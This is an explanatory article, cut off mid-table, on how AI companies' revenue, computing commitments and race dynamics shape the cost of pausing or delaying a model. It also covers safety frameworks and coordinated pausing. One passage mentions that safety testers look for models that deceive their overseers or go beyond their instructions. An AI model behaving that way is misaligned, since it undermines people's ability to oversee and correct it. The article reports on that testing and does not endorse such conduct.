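# Commercial pressure on AI release decisions and the cost of pausing a model

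## How AI companies decide on releases and how models earn money

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. These companies decide largely for themselves when to train a model, when to sell it, and when to restrict or withdraw it. They face commercial pressure because customers can switch to a rival's model, investors expect growth, and data centre owners expect payment under contracts that run for years. Stopping a model, for safety or any other reason, therefore costs money, and the amount depends on how far along the model is.

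### From pretraining to general availability

The first stage of building a model is pretraining. The developer feeds a very large neural network huge amounts of text, code and images, and over weeks or months thousands of specialised chips adjust the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of the material. The resulting model has learned a great deal but makes a poor product, because it continues text rather than doing what a user asks.

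The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a human or an automatic scorer rates the attempts. Training then makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. Much of a current model's skill at long tasks comes from this stage, as do some of its risks, because the model practises acting inside computer systems.

Employees usually use a model before customers do, so it can do valuable work, or damage, before anyone outside the company can buy it. This internal use matters more than it once did because AI companies now use their existing models to build their software, including the software for the next model. More than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026 came from Claude, according to the company's figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

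Safety testing overlaps with all of these stages, since testers often start on unfinished versions of the model. They measure whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and they look for signs that it deceives its overseers or goes beyond its instructions. The company then launches the model, commonly through a staged release, which opens it to a few users first and to more later. The company may also give a preview, showing the model or granting limited access to it before general release. At general availability, anyone who pays and accepts the terms can use the model.

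People use the word "pause" for different events. A *training pause* stops or postpones work on a model that the company is still building. A *release hold* keeps a finished or nearly finished model from customers. A *service interruption* withdraws, suspends or rolls back a model that customers already use. Anthropic delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). This was a training pause, and no customer lost anything they already had. Some cases are harder to classify. A staged release is a release hold for customers still waiting, and a company can stop further training of a model while still selling an earlier version.

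### Who can stop a model

Engineers often halt training runs because of technical faults, without needing to tell anyone outside their team. Executives decide on stops that last weeks or delay a launch.

Release decisions are supposed to follow the company's safety framework, a set of published rules linking a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards it must have. The rules are mostly conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company must have filters against misuse and protection against theft before it goes further. The company writes the rules, can amend them, and runs most of the tests. Some frameworks also have clauses on what happens if a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards.

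AI companies' safety frameworks generally give safety staff an advisory role. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision, and the board could reverse it.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI before he left in 2020, and had 50–60% of the company's computing power for it. He told Big Technology (2025) that he still did not control the timing of releases, and that such matters are "not things that you control just by training the models". Disagreement over who should control them was part of why he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

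Anthropic has an unusual corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside those of shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake. The seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them over a late launch, though they can sell their shares. It is unclear whether the trustees would ever force a delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule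 the trust. He considered the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

Governments can also intervene, usually late, because hardly anyone outside the company knows enough about a model during pretraining to object to it. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusing. Elsewhere, governments may have to rely on broader powers, such as export controls, or on their influence as large customers.

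### Subscriptions, API use and enterprise contracts

A company earns money from a model only once customers can use it. The most familiar source of revenue is a flat monthly subscription to an application such as ChatGPT. In November 2026, OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to a Wall Street Journal report and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Since February 2026, OpenAI has also sold advertising to earn money from users who don't pay.

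AI companies also sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call a model. Customers pay for each unit of text that the model reads or writes. A firm that sells a coding assistant may have no model of its own and pass each request to Claude or GPT. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came from the API.

Enterprise contracts are negotiated deals with large organisations, which may combine employee accounts with API use and add terms on security and support. Business customers now provide most of the revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said this about his company, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). At Anthropic, customers spending at least $100,000 a year produced $12 billion in the first half of 2026, or 74%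 of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026).

API customers can leave fastest. Their programs send text to a model and get text back, and the main suppliers' interfaces are similar enough that switching models may mean changing a few lines of code. With services such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models through one connection, customers only have to change the model's name. Google's Neon model appeared in late November 2026 and was already taking market share in early December, according to OpenRouter data cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That is quick, although OpenRouter users are presumably readier to switch than most customers.

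According to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term commitment and could cut their spending at any time, and five customers brought in roughly a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September. Revenue for that period was $33.24 billion, so those five accounted for about $8 billion.

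Several things can slow a customer's switch to another supplier. A firm that has tuned its instructions to one model has to test everything again on another, and a bank or a hospital may need a new security review. Customers who use several of a supplier's products also have more to replace. In the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's $100,000-a-year customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left. That figure doesn't necessarily show loyalty, because in a market growing this fast a customer can spend nine times as much with Anthropic while sending a rising share of its work to other suppliers.

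OpenAI's autumn sales give a rough idea of how fast revenue responds to a model's reputation. Sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled in October and November. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), written by Wall Street Journal reporters and carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who largely blamed the lacklustre debut of GPT-6's successor, GPT-6.2. The timing is consistent with customers switching easily to competitors but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had also cut its prices sharply and some customers may have held their spending steady rather than left.

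### What the revenue figures measure

Most reported revenue numbers are run-rates. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so a company that took in $1 billion last month has a run-rate of $12 billion even if it took in only $5 billion over the past twelve months. It is neither booked annual revenue nor a forecast. Forlini points out that the revenue can come from a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its run-rate. The Wall Street Journal's reporters describe OpenAI's measure as revenue from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage.

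Anthropic has published how it calculates run-rate revenue. It annualises usage charges over a rolling 28-day window and subscription charges over one month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and it warns that nobody outside the company has verified the internal data. Its booked figures, including the full-year total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), come from the same series of filings. OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts, so its quarterly revenue figure comes from one unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

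| Company and measure | Amount | Date or period | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, run-rate | about $50 billion | end of November 2026 | None; unnamed people in Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI, run-rate | close to $50 billion | end of September 2026 | Finance chief Sarah Friar, in an interview |
| OpenAI, revenue | $10 billion | July to September 2026 | None; the company declined to comment |
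| Anthropic, run-rate | about $81 billion | 31 October 2026 | Company filing, without outside verification |
| Anthropic, revenue | $16.96 billion | July to September 2026 | Company filing |
| Anthropic, revenue | $4.59 billion | full year 2025 | Company filing |

The last row is the most reliable but also the most out of date. It is the most reliable because American securities rules require audits of a prospectus's annual accounts but not its quarterly ones. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion a year, well below the $81 billion run-rate a month later. Some of that gap is real growth in October, and some may come from how the figures are calculated.

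Leaked figures deserve more caution. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Friar's public figure for 30 September was close to $50 billion. The sources may have used another definition or been wrong, but only Friar's figure comes from a named source.

The two companies' revenues are also hard to compare because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Anthropic is very probably the larger seller now, though by less than the table suggests.

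### Computing commitments

Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. It equalled 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Data centres take years to build, so the company has to book much of this capacity before it knows how much its customers will use.

At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a company that orders too little computing capacity cannot serve its customers, while one that orders too much may go bankrupt because it cannot sustain the costs (Storyboard18, 2025). He said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, and that he expected $8–10 billion for 2025. But he thought it would be unwise to assume this growth would continue, so he planned for the low end. (His figures look like year-end run-rates. The accounts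 show booked revenue of $41 million for 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and $4.59 billion for 2025.) He added that some competitors were taking unwise risks, which listeners took as a reference to OpenAI. In an interview that month, later reprinted in part by Fortune (2026), he said he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

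Less than a year later, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, plus another $150–175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the agreements are take-or-pay, meaning that Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. According to the Wall Street Journal's summary of the draft prospectus, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion under such agreements "regardless of actual usage". But from 2027 Anthropic can cancel a lease of SpaceX capacity with 90 days' notice, and other deals depend on what the supplier delivers.

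Anthropic signed these contracts expecting much higher revenue, and it now needs that revenue to arrive roughly on schedule, because the payment dates do not change if a new model ships a few months late. If revenue stopped growing at its October run-rate of $81 billion, the payments due in the first year would take 87% of it, before salaries or any other expenses. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments would average about $117 billion a year, far more than the company's revenue.

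OpenAI is more exposed because it has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to the Wall Street Journal. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, this would be nearly $190 billion a year against a run-rate of about $50 billion, although the schedule and cancellation terms are not public. The November run-rate was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, so OpenAI is already behind the forecast that supported those commitments.

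Neither company is close to running out of money. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to a report in The Information cited by Forlini. At that pace, its reserves would last nearly three years. Either company could pay its bills through a delay of some weeks. A delay long enough to slow their growth would be much harder to absorb, because their spending commitments depend on revenue they haven't earned yet.

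## Why competition makes delay expensive

A company that delays a model may lose sales and its lead, because rivals can release theirs in the meantime. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem with race models, in which several developers each choose how careful to be, and being more careful slows them down.

### A race with one winner

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions count against a team. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

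A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity can represent the share of the rewards it misses if a competitor succeeds first.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.9, B could win with any safety level below 0.7. B would cut its precautions to just below that level, because it would then expect a payoff of almost 0.7, compared with only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it let A win.

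A can prevent this only by cutting its own precautions until B has nothing to gain from undercutting it, which happens when A's safety level is 0.4. To win, B would then have to lower its own safety level to 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2, and it gets the same payoff by letting A win (0.4 × 0.5). A wins the race, with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a large lead can be careful and still win. If A's lead were 0.4 instead of 0.2, it could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. If the lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity rose to 1, the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

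Armstrong and colleagues also worked out how the danger depends on the number of teams and on what they know. They assumed that nature draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Putting µ = 2 and *e* = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
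| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

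The teams are always safest when they know nothing. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on µ and enmity. AI companies are probably closest to the last row because they can test each other's released models, though they know much less about unreleased ones.

Secrecy doesn't help in every model, however. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy can help in a single race because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, but in a continuing relationship it prevents each firm from checking that the other is still going slowly.

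### Cooperation and the safety tax

In the two-team example, both teams would have done better if both had taken full precautions. A would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 for A and 0.5 for B instead of 0.4 and 0.2. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats AI safety as a collective action problem of this kind, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each party expects to gain by defecting.

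Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make it easier for AI developers to cooperate. Three are that developers trust one another ("high trust"), gain a lot from developing AI responsibly together ("shared upside") and lose a lot if nobody does ("shared downside"). The other two are that a careful developer loses little when others are careless ("low exposure") and a careless one gains little when others are careful ("low advantage"). For a company thinking of delaying a model, exposure is the main worry, because its customers may go to a competitor that didn't delay. Askell and colleagues also thought that developers sometimes exaggerate how far their interests conflict, so correcting mistaken beliefs could help even if the market stayed the same.

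*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the trade-off between safety and performance in more detail. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. Two developers with a performance of 10 each have a 50% chance. If one moves computing power to safety and its performance falls to 8, its chance drops to 8/18, or 44%. A small disadvantage therefore matters less than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a developer with even a slightly lower score is certain to lose.

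Another number in the model, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. If θ is 1, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about 1% unless the developer spends more on safety. A high θ means a high "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one. When the tax is high, developers with similar capabilities cut corners on safety, as they do in *Racing to the Precipice*. Giving one developer a large enough subsidy makes the outcome very safe, because that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety, but a small subsidy can make things worse.

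The tax can also be zero or negative, meaning that a developer loses nothing by being careful. Jensen and colleagues gave the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

### Companies that sell many models

These models simplify the AI business in ways that affect the cost of a delay. Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with one winner, in which the losers get nothing from their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models at the same time, release new ones every few months, and can win back customers they lost, so being late once costs them less than it would in the model. But the pressure returns with every release, and a lead lasts only until a rival's next model. The model also leaves out lost sales and the data centre bills companies pay while they work.

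Two later models divide the race into many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in each round in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that one of them has been careless and stop using its products. If customers do leave, even a fairly small chance of exposure can reverse the incentive to be careless. Suppose carelessness makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, so that it gets 60% of the market against a careful rival instead of 50%. If the precautions themselves cost nothing, carelessness becomes less profitable than caution once the chance of being caught exceeds about 17%.

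*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. This suggests that a delay by the leader may ease the pressure on its rivals, while delay will be hardest to accept for a company that has fallen behind. However, the participants were playing a simplified game and had no shareholders, employees or customers to answer to.

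In Gan's model, three AI labs choose how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Faster research brings forward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs. If the labs race, this superhuman AI arrives 18 months after AI that automates software engineering for machine learning, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%.

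The gap comes from how much a month's delay must improve safety before a lab accepts it. Gan measures this with the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. A 75% risk of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least 0.083, which would bring a 75% risk down to about 73%. Of that threshold, 0.0025 reflects the lab's preference for earlier profits, another 0.005 arises because it ignores the danger to the other labs, and the remaining 0.075 or so comes from its wish to beat its rivals.

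These figures do not measure the real cost of a delay. Gan assumed that racing labs would devote half of their computing power to research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If arriving early mattered half as much, the race would take about 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, the race would take under 15 months and the risk would be 81%. The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the race, so the model cannot measure the sales a company loses by delaying.

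In the model, a single delay could matter without being decisive. With Gan's baseline numbers, a lab that arrives one month after two equally fast rivals has about a 32% chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with 33% without the delay. That loss could be trivial or enormous, depending on the value of the prize, which nobody knows.

Race models can therefore show that a company has more reason to hurry when its rivals are close and when arriving first brings large rewards, but not how much more. They are less clear on how rivals respond to one company's restraint. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little if the prize is large compared with what each lab is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is small. Measuring the cost of an actual delay requires data on customers, revenue and rival releases.

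### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic account for competition in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

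Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. A reasonable argument for it is that refusing to offer a dangerous capability prevents little harm once anyone can get it elsewhere. But one careless release could lower standards across the industry. If OpenAI relaxed its rules in response, a third company could cite that decision as a reason to relax its own. The clause's conditions limit this risk, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

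OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. In September, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that existing frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models and that the industry also needed tools for managing safety during development, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*.

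Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

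Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the race models. According to a passage of the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*, if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could force Anthropic to introduce expensive safeguards or even pause. This gave the company a reason not to declare that one had. So when delay is expensive, a strict rule requiring it can make a company's safety tests less trustworthy.

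Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". A rule that depends on a company having a significant lead may rarely apply. Dario Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's site. Anthropic can still delay a model when its policy doesn't require it to, as it did in November 2026 when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

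### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract employees and customers and others then copy them. When people choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He wrote that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

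The argument fits the models in which customers value safety or punish carelessness. It works best for practices that outsiders can see. A bank can check whether a supplier protects its data, but it can't easily tell whether another month of testing would have uncovered a rare and dangerous flaw. If customers don't notice the benefit of a delay, they won't pay for it. Amodei gave no figures for how many recruits or customers Anthropic has gained this way, and as its chief executive he has an interest in the argument being right.

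One recent example supports him. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But evaluators don't necessarily slow a company down, so the commitment was easier to copy than a delay. thezvi has complained that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

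His broader objection is that Anthropic must compete on capability to lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to build more powerful models as well as safer ones. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He added that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, its reputation for safety has not made up for everything it lost by being cautious.

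### Slowing down together

If every company slowed down at the same time, none would fall behind, which is why the labs in Gan's model go so much more slowly under a common rule. A promise alone would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. No lab paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

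Even if companies slowed down together, they would still have to make their data centre payments. A joint slowdown would also favour the leader, because companies that had fallen behind would have to wait longer for a chance to catch up. OpenAI, whose sales stalled in the autumn of 2026, might find that harder to accept than Anthropic would.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines from a legal point of view. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers are told, so that they can stop work on similar models. They then investigate the problem and resume once the models meet agreed safety standards. Pausing together spreads the cost across all the companies and reduces the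 disadvantage of being the first to find a danger.

The difficulty is that American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Courts treat some agreements of this kind as illegal whatever the reasons behind them. The risk depends on how the scheme works:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but also no assurance that others will pause too.
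- If each company signs a separate contract with the same independent auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the pause is more dependable, but a court could treat it as an illegal restriction on output.

Felstead pointed out that the commitments, monitoring and penalties that make a pause effective would also help to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could have to pay three times the damages. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, concluded that existing legal exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

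Despite these problems, support for a joint slowdown grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement acknowledged that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development if necessary, but didn't call for a pause.

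In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for limits on the rate of AI progress, set jointly by companies in democratic countries with government support. He argued that coordination would give them time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. Altman agreed that companies should slow down enough for safety measures to keep up, and wrote that "pacing will be well worth this cost". But he stressed that this did not mean stopping, and the Los Angeles Times reported his view that OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI can adopt its own safety measures alone, but doing so would not stop rivals from continuing at full speed.

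Critics suspected the companies of protecting themselves from competition. The Trump administration described their bid for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* complained that large companies could afford demanding regulations that would crush new companies. The race models don't refute this objection. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' combined payoff, as a cartel would, and leaves out what customers lose by waiting. Reducing the number of competitors can make a race safer, but it can also enrich the companies that remain.

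A law that applied to every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says he also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable, and that he wanted a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic will wait much longer if its competitors must wait too, though Amodei may also expect the danger to grow by the time a law passes.

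An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them, so a long slowdown could reduce the whole American industry's lead even if no American company gained on another.

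## How the cost of a pause changes from training to deployment

A company has to estimate the cost of a delay in dollars to weigh it against other business decisions. A pause during training delays future income, while withdrawing a model from customers cuts off income the company is already earning.

The estimates below are for an invented company with run-rate revenue of $60 billion, or about $164 million a day. This is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's run-rate revenue in the autumn of 2026. The company is training a new model that would raise its revenue by 10%, and its main existing model earns 40% of its revenue. The estimates count lost revenue rather than lost profit, but the two are close for a short pause because most of the company's data centre bills are fixed.

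### A model still in training

The cost of a training pause has three parts:

*extra revenue per day from the new model × days of delay + lasting damage from a smaller lead − value of the computing freed*

In the example, the new model would bring in $6 billion a year, or about $16 million a day, so the company would forgo about $690 million in a six-week delay. Its existing models would keep earning as before. *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic, for instance, released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November 2026, in the same month that it had planned to start the pretraining it postponed.

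The $690 million already covers the sales missed during the delay, so the second part of the formula should include only damage that continues after the launch. Suppose the company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. After a six-week delay, it still launches first and may suffer no lasting damage. If it is only one month ahead, the rival launches first and some customers sign contracts with the rival. If those customers are worth 2% of revenue and stay away for a year, the company loses another $1.2 billion, and the delay costs $1.9 billion in total.

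How much ground a company loses by pausing also depends on whether its rivals are delayed. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as the pause slowed Anthropic. If he was right, Anthropic lost little of its lead over OpenAI, although it still lost time against companies that kept going.

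A delay this early may also postpone the launch by less than its full length. If the company makes up two of the six weeks later in development, the cost falls to $460 million. That may not be a real saving if the company makes up the time by cutting two weeks of safety testing.

### A finished model

A release hold forgoes the same $16 million a day. The company may have already spent billions of dollars on training, but that money is gone whenever the model launches, so it doesn't add to the cost of waiting. The spending can still affect the decision, since executives have to explain why an expensive model is earning nothing.

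Other things do make a late hold more expensive than an early one. The company has no later stage to catch up in. It may have promised large customers a date, bought advertising and reserved computing for the launch. A finished model also becomes less competitive as rivals release new ones. If it would be the best on the market for four months, until a rival's next release, a six-week hold uses up about a third of the time when it can earn the most. The chips that trained it are probably already in use for other work, so the hold frees only the capacity that the company had set aside for customers.

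The company's staff can still get some value from the model during the hold, unless the safety concern also rules out internal use.

Some pauses cost almost nothing because the company would have had to wait anyway. According to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026), when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave access to only a handful of business customers while it added computing capacity. Further safety tests run during a wait like that don't delay any sales.

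### A model that customers already use

For a service interruption, the calculation starts from current revenue:

*current revenue per day × share earned by the model × share of use that doesn't move to a fallback model × days of interruption + churn + refunds + harm to users*

A fallback model is an older or weaker model that customers can use when another is unavailable. The invented company's main model earns about $66 million a day. If the company pauses the model and 70% of its use moves to a fallback, the company loses the other 30% of that revenue, or about $20 million a day. If it has no fallback, it loses the full $66 million.

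Because older models often cost customers less, the share of use that moves to a fallback model can overstate the share of revenue the company keeps. If 70% of use moves to a model at half the price, the company keeps only 35% of the revenue and loses about $43 million a day.

How quickly a pause reduces revenue also depends on how customers pay. API customers' payments stop as soon as their requests do. Monthly subscribers have already paid and may not notice an interruption of a few hours. After a longer one, they may ask for refunds or cancel, and large customers may claim credits if their contracts guarantee availability.

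Churn can easily become the largest cost. If customers who provide 5% of the main model's revenue leave for good, the company loses $1.2 billion in the following year, even if the interruption lasted only a week and cost $138 million in direct sales. A few departures might be enough to cause a loss that large. Anthropic's five largest customers average about 5% of its revenue each. If the invented company lost one customer of that relative size, it would lose $3 billion a year, more than it would lose by suspending its main model for six weeks with no fallback.

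Harm to users is harder to include in the cost of a pause, because the AI company's accounts show only the losses that a contract or court makes it pay for. A hospital that relies on a model for record-keeping may need extra staff when the model becomes unavailable, and a small software firm may lose customers. A government or a board concerned with the public interest should count these losses even if the company doesn't pay for them.

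Physical product recalls have a different pattern of costs. A carmaker has to find and repair each car, but the owners can often keep driving until their appointment. An AI company can cheaply withdraw a model from every user within minutes and put another in its place, but the disruption is expensive because every customer loses the model at once.

### When a delay costs more than a suspension

With the original figures, suspending the existing model costs slightly more per day than delaying the new one, but different assumptions can reverse the order. The table shows the cost per day of a six-week stop, before churn, when one assumption changes at a time.

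| Change to the example | Delaying the new model | Suspending the existing model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 million | $20 million |
| 90% of use moves to a fallback | $16 million | $7 million |
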